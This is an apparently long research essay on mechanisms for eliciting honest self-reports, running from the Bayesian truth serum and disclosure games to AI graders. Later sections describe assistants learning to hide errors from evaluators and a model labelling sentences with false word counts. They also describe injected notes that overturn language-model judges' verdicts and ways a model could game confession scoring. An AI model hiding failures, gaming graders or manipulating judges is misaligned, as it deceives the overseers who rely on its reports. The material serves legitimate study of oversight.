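Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of writers who give answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ the geometric mean of all the predictions for that answer (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ predictions). Anyone who gives answer $k$ earns the information score

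$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

which is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 30 per cent of the writers admit skipping a page. Those who admitted it had predicted that 34 per cent would, and the others had predicted 16 per cent. The geometric means of the predictions are then 0.20 for "yes" and 0.78 for "no", which don't have to add up to 1. Each "yes" scores $\ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41$ and each "no" scores $\ln(0.70/0.78) = -0.11$.

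The other part of the score rewards good predictions. A writer who predicted the shares $y_k$ receives

$$\alpha \sum_k \bar x_k \ln\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive weight that the client chooses. This is the logarithmic rule applied to the distribution of answers, which the client can see. A perfect prediction earns zero. With $\alpha = 1$, a prediction of 34 per cent loses 0.004 points and one of 16 per cent loses 0.061.

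The method works only for categorical answers, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out. The client can use it to ask whether a writer complied, but not to elicit a probability such as 0.7.

### Why the truth pays

In hindsight, every writer in the example would have earned more by saying "yes". But they have to answer before they know the result, and their own conduct is evidence about it.

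A writer who skipped a page has at least one example of skipping, so they expect it to be more common than other writers do. They predict that 34 per cent will say "yes", and know that people who read every page will predict less. The average prediction should therefore be below 34 per cent, which makes "yes" look underpredicted. A writer who read every page expects only 16 per cent to say "yes" and the average prediction to be higher, so "no" looks underpredicted to them. Each writer expects their true answer to be surprisingly common, even if they also expect to be in the minority.

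The argument depends on people treating their own answer as evidence about how others will answer. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites many experiments in which people do this. In the best known, from 1977, students willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would do the same than unwilling students did.

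The size of the incentive depends on what the writers believed beforehand. The predictions of 34 and 16 per cent follow from Bayes's rule if all writers start with the same beliefs about the share of skippers, described by a beta distribution with parameters 0.89 and 3.67 and a mean of about 20 per cent. If everyone else is truthful, these are the expected information scores:

| What the writer did | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
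|---|---|---|
| Skipped a page | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| Read every page | −0.69 | 0.02 |

A writer who lies about skipping scores 0.51 points less than one who admits it. If admitting the skip costs the writer a 40-euro fee, the client has to pay about 80 euros per point to make honesty worthwhile.

### When the incentive disappears

Kong and Schoenebeck, in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), list the four assumptions behind Prelec's theorem:

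- everyone starts with the same prior beliefs;
- those beliefs treat all respondents alike;
- once the true share is known, one person's answer is no further evidence about another's;
- the group is so large that no single answer changes the totals.

Together these imply that people who give the same answer also make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec concede that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably in practice.

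According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models not to flatter their users, Prelec identified two conditions under which the incentive fades. One is public information about how common each answer is. If the client has already announced that 30 per cent of writers skip pages, and all the writers believe it, everyone predicts 30 per cent. Both answers then earn $\ln 1 = 0$, so lying doesn't lower a writer's score. Partial knowledge also removes much of the incentive. If the writers' prior beliefs carry as much weight as an honest tally of 100 colleagues, 30 of whom skipped, lying lowers the score by only about 0.02 points, and the client would have to pay about 1,700 euros per point to outweigh the 40-euro fee.

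Prelec's other condition is that people give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose an experienced writer skipped an annex after recognizing it as standard text. The writer thinks hardly anyone else would dare, so puts the share of skippers at 10 per cent, and expects the group's predictions to average 0.20 for "yes" and 0.78 for "no", as before. Saying "yes" should then earn $\ln(0.10/0.20) = -0.69$ and saying "no" $\ln(0.90/0.78) = 0.14$, so people who consider their own misconduct unusual do better to deny it.

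As in peer prediction, truth-telling is only one of several equilibria. Kong and Schoenebeck restate Prelec's result that no other equilibrium gives a higher average information score. But when $\alpha = 1$, everyone's total scores always add up to zero, so the group as a whole gains nothing by settling on the truthful equilibrium.

### Small groups and choice matching

In a group of five, one person's answer changes the shares that determine everyone's score. In 2012, Jens Witkowski and David Parkes introduced a version for yes-or-no questions that needs only three respondents. The client takes a second writer's prediction and raises it if the first writer says "yes", or lowers it by the same amount if they say "no". The amount is the largest that keeps the prediction between 0 and 1 whichever way it moves. The client then uses the Brier rule to score the adjusted prediction against a third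 writer's answer.

If the second writer predicts 0.16, the forecast becomes 0.32 after a "yes" and 0 after a "no". Under the prior beliefs above, and after learning of that prediction, a first writer who skipped would put the chance of a third "yes" at 0.29, while one who read every page would put it at 0.14. Since 0.29 is closer to 0.32 and 0.14 is closer to 0, both do best by telling the truth. The writers still need a common prior, but the client doesn't have to know it.

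Kong and Schoenebeck score respondents in pairs. Each respondent earns points for predicting the other's answer, and loses points if the two give the same answer but different predictions. A skipper who falsely answers "no" but honestly predicts 34 per cent loses points when paired with a truthful "no" who predicted 16 per cent. Truth-telling is a strict equilibrium whenever different answers lead to different predictions and the prior is symmetric across respondents.

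In 2019, Cvitanić and co-authors removed the need for a common prior with a method called choice matching. The respondent answers the question and performs a separate task that the client can score, such as making a forecast. Part of the payment depends on the respondent's own score, and the rest on the average score of the other people who gave the same answer. If the task is to predict the share of "yes" answers, a skipper who believes the share is 34 per cent expects other skippers' forecasts to score $(0.34-0.16)^2 = 0.032$ better under the Brier rule than the readers' forecasts of 16 per cent. Saying "no" would tie part of the skipper's payment to forecasts the skipper considers worse.

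Choice matching still requires people with the same true answer to approach the task in much the same way, and people with different answers to approach it differently. It does not help with the experienced writer who thinks only 10 per cent skip. To that writer, the readers' forecast of 16 per cent looks better than the skippers' forecast of 34, so the writer still expects a higher score for answering "no".

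### A survey of research misconduct

The best-known application of the truth serum to self-reported misconduct is a survey that Prelec and two colleagues published in 2012. They wrote to 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities and received 2,155 responses. The researchers asked respondents whether they had engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, what percentage of other psychologists had, and what percentage of those would admit it.

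The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people according to their answers. Instead, they told one group that the size of a donation to a charity of each respondent's choice would depend on how truthful the answers were, as measured by an algorithm published in *Science*. They linked to the article but did not explain the formula. They told the control group only that they would make a donation for each respondent. These are the admission rates for five of the practices:

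| Practice | Control group | Truth-serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after finding the hoped-for result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The difference in admission rates passed the researchers' threshold for ten comparisons only for early stopping and false claims of prediction. The admission rate for falsifying data almost tripled, but fewer than 40 people can have admitted it, and the difference could be due to chance. The truth serum raised the average admission rate for the nine lesser practices from 33.0 to 36.6 per cent. The two groups gave similar estimates of how common the practices were among colleagues, as one would expect if the incentive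 mainly affected answers that people had a reason to falsify.

The truth-serum group received both an appeal to honesty and a reward for it. Prelec and his colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which of the two mattered.

### Payment without an appeal to honesty

Weaver and Prelec came closer to separating the two. Their participants said whether they recognized names, brands and terms, a third of which the researchers had invented. Anyone who claimed to recognize an invented item was lying, careless or mistaken.

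In the first experiment, with 133 people, participants in the truth-serum groups were told that the scoring rewarded honesty and that the top third would receive $25. They claimed to recognize 14 per cent of the invented items, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. Paying people ten cents for each item they claimed to recognize raised the control figure to 42 per cent but left the truth-serum figure at 14. The truth-serum groups saw their scores only at the end and could not learn from them, so the promise alone must have produced this effect.

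In the second experiment, 117 people saw a payment after every item. The truth-serum group claimed to know 13 per cent of the invented items, against 24 per cent for the control group. The third experiment kept these payments but gave no explanation and did not ask for honesty. Its 27 participants claimed to know 19 per cent of the invented items overall, but the rate fell during the survey. In the last quarter it was below the rates in both earlier groups, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

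This is the best evidence that the payments themselves can change answers. But the participants answered 60 questions, which gave them time to learn that claiming to know unfamiliar names lost them money. A writer who answers a single question about a skipped page can't learn this way. The payments were also based on the scores of an earlier, fairly honest group, so the new participants' lies could not distort them.

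Such distortion can occur when enough people lie and the group underestimates how many do, because the lie then becomes the surprisingly common answer. In the first experiment, Weaver and Prelec also calculated scores for the people they had paid only for claiming to recognize items. In that group, a false claim to know an invented item would have earned 0.23 points on average, and an honest denial 0.08.

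In a further experiment, one group of participants signed an oath to tell the truth, another received truth-serum payments instead, and both earned 15 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. The oath group claimed to recognize 52 per cent of the invented items, compared with 21 per cent for the truth-serum group. No group had neither treatment, so the experiment can't show whether the oath had any effect, but it clearly didn't stop people from lying for small sums.

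Weaver and Prelec also asked people to vote on donating $4 each to a US arts agency. When the vote was binding, 44 per cent voted in favour, compared with 76 per cent when it was hypothetical. With truth-serum payments, the hypothetical figure fell to 47 per cent. Only 114 people took part across four groups, but the binding vote gives a benchmark that most surveys lack.

### Two attempts that found no benefit

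Later researchers have tested the truth serum in registered reports, for which reviewers approve the methods and analysis before the researchers collect any data. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to repeat a study in which it had changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions. They divided 706 British participants among four groups:

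- a control group with no bonus;
- a group that predicted other people's answers alongside their own, also without a bonus;
- a group whose top third, ranked by the "quality" of their answers, would receive £1;
- a truth-serum group with the same £1 bonus, which also made predictions alongside their answers and learned that an algorithm would score their honesty.

The truth-serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the control group's on any question. A few other comparisons between groups showed differences, but these disappeared in tests that allowed for chance variation in both groups. The study could have missed small effects. It also asked questions about free will, torture and the nature of truth, which people have little reason to answer dishonestly.

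Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, chose statements that people might be ashamed to endorse, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". They assigned 877 people to a control group or to one of two truth-serum groups, in which the half with the highest scores would earn a bonus. One of these groups received part of the bonus midway through the survey, to show that the researchers would pay. All three groups predicted other people's answers.

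Neville and Williams expected people to agree more with the statements under the truth serum, but they agreed less. On a scale from 10 to 50, the truth-serum groups averaged 23.1 and 22.9, compared with 25.0 in the control group. The early payment made no detectable difference.

People who learn that an algorithm is judging their answers may try harder to make a good impression. Neville and Williams also suggest that they themselves may have misjudged which answers their participants considered respectable. For example, agreeing that younger people are more productive at work may have been the conventional answer in a fairly young sample. If so, less agreement could mean more honesty. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what people really thought.

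### What a higher admission rate proves

The survey of psychologists raises the same problem in reverse. In the control group, 27 per cent admitted having presented an unexpected finding as predicted, compared with 35 per cent in the truth serum group. These rates fit two explanations. If half the respondents had done so, and nobody confessed falsely, the truth serum raised the admission rate among them from 54 to 70 per cent. If only 27 per cent had done so, the control group may have been entirely honest, and the truth serum produced false confessions.

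Prelec and his colleagues assumed that people rarely confess to shameful things they haven't done. That assumption is convincing for falsified data, but less so for practices that many respondents defended and that have no sharp boundary, because someone trying to be truthful may start counting borderline cases. Admission rates can also change a great deal without any incentive. In a smaller survey of 133 conference attendees, the same researchers asked about 25 practices. People admitted to 3.8 on average when they could answer only yes or no, and 6.0 when they could choose "once or twice". That difference is far larger than the one the truth serum made.

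If nobody confesses falsely, the admission rate is a lower bound on how many respondents engaged in the practice, but not for the whole profession, because nearly two-thirds of the psychologists contacted did not respond. The researchers also combined admissions with respondents' guesses about their colleagues, which gave an estimate of 9 per cent for falsifying data, compared with the 1.7 per cent who admitted it. Most of that estimate therefore comes from unchecked guesses.

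Researchers can avoid the problem if they know the true rate for the group, even if they don't know who is lying. Neville and Williams cite large experiments by Frank and colleagues (2017) in which people reported private coin flips and dice rolls, and the results were encouraging for the truth serum. But one person's flip or roll is no evidence about anyone else's, so in theory the truth serum gives people no incentive to report their own honestly. Any extra honesty in those games probably came from participants being told that honesty would pay.

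## When the grader's verdict depends on the report itself

The truth serum doesn't work with a single answerer, so a client who has only one is more likely to give the summary and the self-report to a judge, who decides whether the summary complied. The judge may be a person or a language model, as in the training of models to confess their violations. Reading the report helps the judge know where to look, for example when the answerer writes "I skipped the annex." But the verdict can then depend on what the answerer says, which violates an assumption behind the corrected payments for an imperfect check.

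That assumption dates back to the beginning of the theory. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy's 1956 paper assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying "can influence the predicted event".

### Reports that bring about their own confirmation

Suppose the answerer says either "I complied" or "I did not", and the client awards one point if the judge agrees. An answerer who left out a deadline scores best, on average, with the statement the judge is more likely to uphold. If the judge upholds 90 per cent of true confessions and 60 per cent of false assurances, confessing scores 0.3 points more on average. If the judge can't open the annex and believes 95 per cent of confident assurances, lying scores 0.05 points more.

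So the payment rewards truth only if a true account is easier to support than a false one. An answerer who confesses can point to the missing deadline, while one who falsely claims nothing is missing is exposed if the grader finds it. But if the answerer skipped a page without deadlines, there is no evidence for either account, and the payment rewards whichever sounds more plausible.

With stated probabilities, let $f(r)$ be the chance that the judge passes the summary after reading the report $r$. The expected Brier loss is

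$$f(r)\,(1-r)^2 + (1-f(r))\,r^2 = (r-f(r))^2 + f(r)\,(1-f(r)).$$

The term $(r-f(r))^2$ is the mismatch between the report and the verdict. The other term is the uncertainty of the verdict, which the answerer could not affect when the outcome was fixed. Now a bold report can reduce it. Suppose the judge gives weight $w$ to the report and the rest to its own findings, so that $f(r) = (1-w)\,p + w\,r$. For an answerer who believes 0.7, a truthful report has an expected loss of 0.21 whatever the weight, and these are the best reports:

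| Weight on the report | Best report | Chance of a pass | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.180 |

With a weight of 0.3, the best report is 0.85, which matches neither the answerer's belief nor the probability that the judge passes the summary. If the judge believes the report, the answerer can reduce the loss to zero by claiming either certain compliance or certain failure.

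In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study the same problem for forecasts that influence events, such as a newspaper's prediction of a bank run. They call a report $r$ a fixed point if it equals $f(r)$, the probability of the event once the forecaster has made that report. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where the only fixed point is not the best report. In their simulations, the best reports were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it in a model with audits.

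For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a payer can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the report's influence is bounded. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows how:

$$r - f(r) = f'(r)\,\frac{G'(r)}{G''(r)}.$$

The payer needs a convex curve whose slope is small compared with its curvature. For $G(r) = e^{10r}$, the slope is 0.1 times the curvature everywhere, and at a weight of 0.3 the answerer reports 0.74 instead of 0.85. But the curvature is about 22,000 times larger at 1 than at 0, so the penalty for misreporting a low belief is negligible compared with the penalty for misreporting a high one. With more than two outcomes, no rule brings the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point.

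A fixed point is a good standard for forecasts of bank runs because it means the forecast is accurate. When a judge's verdict replaces the event, a fixed point means only that the report agrees with the judge, so if the judge accepts every report, every report is a fixed point.

### Steering a judge and exploiting its bias

The client can still act on a useful report. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) separates the decision that a report may influence from the label that determines the reporter's pay. For example, a client who reads "I skipped the annex" can have someone read the annex and correct the summary, but the verdict that sets the reporter's pay should come from a process that the report does not affect.

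Della Penna measures how far a real judge falls short of this by comparing its verdict with a reference label. The client commits in advance to a way of producing this label that depends on the report only through the decision it led to. The leakage $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference, over all reports and all sets of verdicts, between the probability that the judge's verdict is in the set and the probability that the reference label is. For a pass-or-fail verdict, it is the largest difference in the probability of a pass over all reports.

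This measure combines two faults, steering and a fixed bias. Suppose the client counts any report above 0.5 as "yes" and gives one point if the judge agrees. The answerer believes exactly 0.5, so the truthful report counts as "no". If the verdict comes from a reference label that passes half of such summaries, both answers earn 0.50 on average. If it comes from a judge that passes 55 per cent of summaries after a "yes" but 50 per cent after a "no", the answerer can steer the verdict, and a false "yes" earns 0.05 more than the truth. If the judge passes 55 per cent whatever the answerer says, it has a fixed bias, and a false "yes" earns 0.55, which is 0.10 more than the truth.

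Hiding the report from the judge prevents steering but doesn't remove the bias. An experiment that varies the report and checks whether the verdict changes won't detect the bias, because the bias doesn't depend on the report.

### What leakage costs

The effect on honesty also depends on the payment's label sensitivity $L$, which is the most that a change of verdict can change the pay for a given report. For the Brier score $L = 1$, because the verdict can turn a loss of zero into a loss of one for an answerer who claimed certainty. Della Penna proves that

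$$\text{honesty margin with the judge} \;\ge\; \text{honesty margin with the reference label} - 2L\varepsilon.$$

Leakage can lower the expected pay for the truth by up to $L\varepsilon$ and raise the expected pay for a lie by the same amount, which explains the factor of 2. The biased judge in the example shrinks the gap between the two by exactly $2 \times 1 \times 0.05 = 0.10$, so no tighter bound holds in general.

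Under the Brier score, a leakage of 0.05 can therefore remove up to 0.10 from the honesty margin $(r-p)^2$, so the rule is no longer guaranteed to deter misreports smaller than $\sqrt{0.10}$, or about 0.32. These misreports include every possible overclaim by an answerer whose belief is 0.7.

This bound is a worst case over all beliefs and reports. A direct calculation for the Brier score gives a maximum erosion of $\varepsilon\,(|2p-1| + |2r-1|)$, so an answerer with belief 0.7 could still profit from claiming up to about 0.96. But in Della Penna's Brier example, an answerer who believes 0.5 steers the verdict by 0.05 and gains only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The bound offers no protection for the logarithmic score unless the client caps it, because its sensitivity is otherwise infinite.

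Higher pay can outweigh a side stake, meaning anything the answerer gains or loses from a report apart from its score. It can't outweigh leakage, because it raises the reward for swaying the judge in proportion to the reward for honesty. Suppose the answerer believes 0.5 but would gain 40 euros from claiming 0.9. The honesty margin is 0.16, so without leakage the client has to pay more than 250 euros per point to make honesty more profitable. By the direct calculation for the Brier score, a leakage of 0.05 can remove up to 0.04 of that margin, which would leave 0.12 and raise the minimum to about 333 euros. If the answerer believes 0.7 and claims 0.9, the margin is only 0.04 and the same leakage can remove up to 0.06, so the answerer may earn more by lying however much the client pays.

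### How easily a sentence moves a judge

A leakage of 0.05 may be optimistic for language models. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four models as judges of work done by AI agents. The judges could read the full record of the agent's actions, run code and query databases. The researchers took cases that a judge had decided correctly and added a sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had reached their destination but still marked the work as failed.

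In 67 to 75 per cent of these harmful reversals by the two Claude models, made by Anthropic, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. These two judges also changed their verdicts more often in cases where they had taken more investigative steps.

The researchers attributed the sentence to an expert, so the figures don't directly measure the effect of a self-report. When they placed it in the record of the agent's own work, which is closer to a self-report, the effect was about half as large. Wording mattered too. An assertion moved the main judge more than a request to check something, and "definitely" moved it more than "might". That could put honest reporters at a disadvantage, because a liar can say "definitely" where an honest person who is unsure of their work would say "might".

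On four of the five sets of tasks, notes that falsely reported failure led the judge to reverse more correct verdicts than notes that falsely reported success. If self-reports work the same way, judges will accept confessions, even false ones, more readily than assurances. Brown and colleagues tried simple countermeasures, which reduced the harmful reversals but did not eliminate them. The countermeasures also suppressed cases in which a note had corrected the judge's mistake.

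### Keeping the report out of its own verdict

Della Penna's most direct remedy is to produce the label without using the report being scored. If several advisers answer the same question, the client can score each one against the majority of the others. This penalises lies more than paying everyone according to the group's decision and the eventual outcome. Under group payment, with 11 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, one report changes the majority in only about 10 per cent of cases. If payments range over one point, a lie therefore lowers the liar's average payment by at most 0.10, and with 51 advisers by at most 0.0014. When each adviser is scored against the majority of the others, a lie lowers it by 0.32 with 11 advisers and 0.40 with 51. This method still has the usual weaknesses of peer prediction, including collusion and shared mistakes.

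For a single self-report, the client can use a judge who sees the summary and the contract but not the report. Like the junior colleague, this judge has error rates that don't depend on the report, but an answerer who knows what the judge overlooks can still exploit those oversights. The judge also loses any information a sincere confession would have provided.

The client can also replace the judge's verdict with the reference label in a random share $a$ of cases, which lowers the leakage to $(1-a)\,\varepsilon$. If $m$ is the honesty margin under the reference label and $D$ the most that the answerer can gain from a side stake, honesty is the best policy whenever

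$$a > 1 - \frac{m - D}{2L\varepsilon}.$$

With a leakage of 0.05 and no side stake, using reference labels in more than 60 per cent of cases will deter a claim of 0.9 on a belief of 0.7. Fewer may be enough, because the condition allows for the worst case under any payment with the same sensitivity. Under the Brier score, leakage can reduce the margin against this claim by at most 0.06 instead of 0.10, so just over a third of cases is enough. As with random audits, the selection of cases must not depend on the report.

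Testing can reveal leakage but can't show that it is small, because an untested report might move the judge further. Della Penna therefore recommends limiting leakage by design, for example by adding enough random noise to the verdict that no report can change its probabilities by more than a set factor. The noise also weakens the reward for honesty. Della Penna proposes experiments to measure these quantities but reports none, so it is unclear how well the remedies would work with real judges.

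### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

An answerer can mislead a judge who reads none of its statements by controlling what the judge sees. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs, developers infer a reward that would explain those choices, and training pushes the model towards outputs with a high inferred reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the evaluators see only some of what the model did (partial observability).

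In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation is worth another 10, and a failed one costs 5. The assistant can suppress the error message, which costs a further amount $h$ because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Let $h = 5$, and suppose the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.2:

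| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −9 | −1 |
| Stopped after the drivers | Drivers only | 1 | −1 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an assistant that leaves errors visible is worth 3.5 on average, and the evaluator rates it 3.5. An assistant that hides errors is worth 1 but gets a rating of 5, so training on the ratings teaches assistants to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant gets a higher rating than the truly best behaviour would by making the evaluator overestimate its work more. In general, hiding errors gets the higher rating if the evaluator's suspicion is below $5/(5+h)$, which is 50 per cent here. In simulations,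 the learned behaviour changed at exactly this threshold.

Greater suspicion can cause a different fault. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in five, and the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.6. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the evaluator rates a log that shows only the drivers at −5. An open attempt to install CUDA is worth −1 on average and is rated −1, so training reinforces the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the model gives up true value to keep the evaluator from underestimating its work. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator observes, any behaviour that training on the ratings leads to and that isn't truly best shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

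Developers could do better if they knew what evaluators believe after each observation. They could then infer from the comparisons how much the evaluator values each observation relative to the others, averaged over everything the evaluator thinks might have happened. The feedback identifies the true value of every course of events, up to an added constant, if and only if no other reward would produce the same averages. This condition resembles the limit on what an imperfect check can reward.

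The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback reveals only an average of the two cases. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations where ordinary training had led to the wrong behaviour. The correction produced the best behaviour in three of them. In one of those three, the feedback did not identify the reward, and they attributed that success to luck.

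Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the correction less demanding. Evaluators are unlikely to have beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. In an early training experiment, evaluators approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to be holding the ball on video. A developer who knows about the mistake can treat the approval as approval of grasping. The feedback identifies the true values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believe they see. Developers who don't know the evaluators' exact features can use a broader model that can represent them. Lang and Forré suggest building one from existing AI models, but they have not tested this.

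### When silence counts as bad news

In the CUDA example, the assistant benefits from hiding errors because the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of an incomplete log. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the evaluator knew how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied readers who reason this way in classic 1981 models. In these models, the sender of a message "can share nothing but the truth", in the words of *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), but doesn't have to share all of it.

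Suppose a tamper-proof log records how many pages of a ten-page contract the answerer read. Every number from one to ten is equally likely, and the answerer can show the log or keep it private. The client pays more the more pages it thinks the answerer read. If everyone stayed silent, the client would assume an average of 5.5 pages, so answerers who read six or more would show their logs. The client would then assume that those who stayed silent had read three pages on average, so those who read four or five would show theirs too. This continues until only answerers who read a single page have no reason to show their logs. The client therefore learns how many pages each answerer read without running a check or scoring a report.

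The argument fails if the answerer may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains. Suppose the system fails to save the log half the time. Answerers who read one to four pages can then stay silent, and the client can't distinguish them from those with no log. The client estimates that a silent answerer read about 4.6 pages, so only those who read five or more disclose.

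Disclosure can also be incomplete if the client has only a few possible responses, as *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses. If the client accepts any summary when it expects that the answerer read at least five pages, every answerer can stay silent, because the average of 5.5 pages is high enough. Grossman and Milgrom also assume that every sender wants to move the receiver's beliefs in the same direction. But an answerer who wants a longer deadline next time might prefer to look slow, and would not mind if the client took silence as a sign of little reading.

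The argument also depends on evidence that the answerer can't forge. A language model can write a convincing list of the pages it read, so the list is evidence only if a separate system recorded it. Even then, the client has to know what the system would normally have recorded, or it won't notice that something is missing.

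## Training language models to report their own compliance

A language model's list of the pages it read doesn't by itself prove that it read them, but developers can try to train the model to write honest lists. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second text, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model reports how far the answer complied with its instructions.

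The developer requests the confession once the answer is finished, by sending a system message (an instruction from whoever operates the model). The confession covers only the last answer and has three parts:

- a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied;
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each of them;
- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

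In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model has trouble counting words, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which makes the letter look compliant. In its confession, it marks this requirement as failed and notes that the opening sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words.

### A reward for the report alone

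During training, a separate reward model (a model that grades outputs) scores the confession on whether it lists all the objectives, analyzes compliance accurately, and covers the uncertainties. OpenAI applies this score only to the confession, so an admission does not change the answer's reward.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, compares this training to an anonymous tip line that the model can use to turn itself in. Unlike a human informant, the model keeps what it gained from misbehaving.

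This is like the client with the contract paying the same fee whether or not the answerer certifies the summary, so a false certificate no longer earns an extra 40 euros. If the confession's score also counted towards the answer's score, the model could score higher by committing violations that are easy to admit.

The separation applies only to rewards during training. If developers withdraw or retrain models because of what the models confess, a model that anticipates this still has an incentive not to confess.

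### What the judge's verdicts elicit

OpenAI trains models to write confessions without knowing for certain whether each answer complied. If it knew, it could penalize violations directly. The reward model scores each confession without a true label to compare it with, and nothing guarantees that its scores are strictly proper. OpenAI instead assumes that a truthful account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a false one that gets a high score.

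Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a programming task. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving the problem properly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader earns more reward. Even if a false confession would also succeed half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. They expect this to be the usual case, because a model that cheated on purpose can show how, and the judge then has to verify only that fault instead of searching the whole answer.

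This compares two reports by a model that knows it cheated. Often the model is unsure, and the verdict on each objective is only a yes or a no. Suppose the judge gives one point for each verdict it accepts. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the chances that it accepts "complied" when the answer did and didn't comply, and let $v_1$ and $v_0$ be the corresponding chances for "did not comply". As with any yes-or-no question, the model does best to claim compliance when its belief exceeds a cut-off set by the payments. If $c_1 > v_1$ and $v_0 > c_0$, the cut-off is

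$$\frac{v_0 - c_0}{(v_0 - c_0) + (c_1 - v_1)}.$$

With a perfect judge, the cut-off is 0.5. The table shows the cut-offs for a judge who accepts 90 per cent of true assurances, 95 per cent of true admissions and 30 per cent of false admissions.

| False assurances the judge accepts | Gain from admitting a known violation | Belief above which the model claims compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
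| 80% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 97% | −0.02 | any belief |

"Complied" can therefore mean different things within one confession. For a word limit, which the judge can check fairly well, it may mean that the model probably complied, but for a requirement the judge can hardly check, it may mean only that the model isn't quite certain it failed. A reader can't tell which meaning applies without knowing how often the judge accepts false claims of compliance for each kind of requirement.

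A developer could add a bonus for admissions that the judge accepts. A bonus of half a point raises the cut-off in the third row from 0.08 to 0.54. But if the judge accepts 70 per cent of false admissions instead of 30, a model that is certain it complied scores 1.05 points on average if it falsely admits failure and 0.90 if it reports that it complied. The experiments with misleading notes suggest that this is a real risk, because false reports of failure usually swayed judges more than false reports of success.

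### Violations left off the list

A model can also avoid admitting a violation by leaving the objective off its list. Suppose the judge accepts honest entries about the summary's length and language 98 per cent of the time, but an honest entry about the deadlines only 80 per cent of the time. Averaging over all entries gives an expected score of 0.92 with the deadlines on the list and 0.98 without them. If the score is the total instead, the model can raise it by adding trivial objectives, such as giving the summary a title.

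That is why the scoring needs to reward a complete list separately, as OpenAI's does. But the judge can penalize an omission only if it detects it. Suppose it detects a missing objective 2 per cent of the time and wrongly rejects an honest admission of the same violation 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because the explanation is complicated. If the two penalties are equal, the model scores better on average by leaving the objective out. To change this, the penalty for a detected omission has to be more than two and a half times the penalty for a rejected admission, and no penalty is large enough if the judge never identifies the objective.

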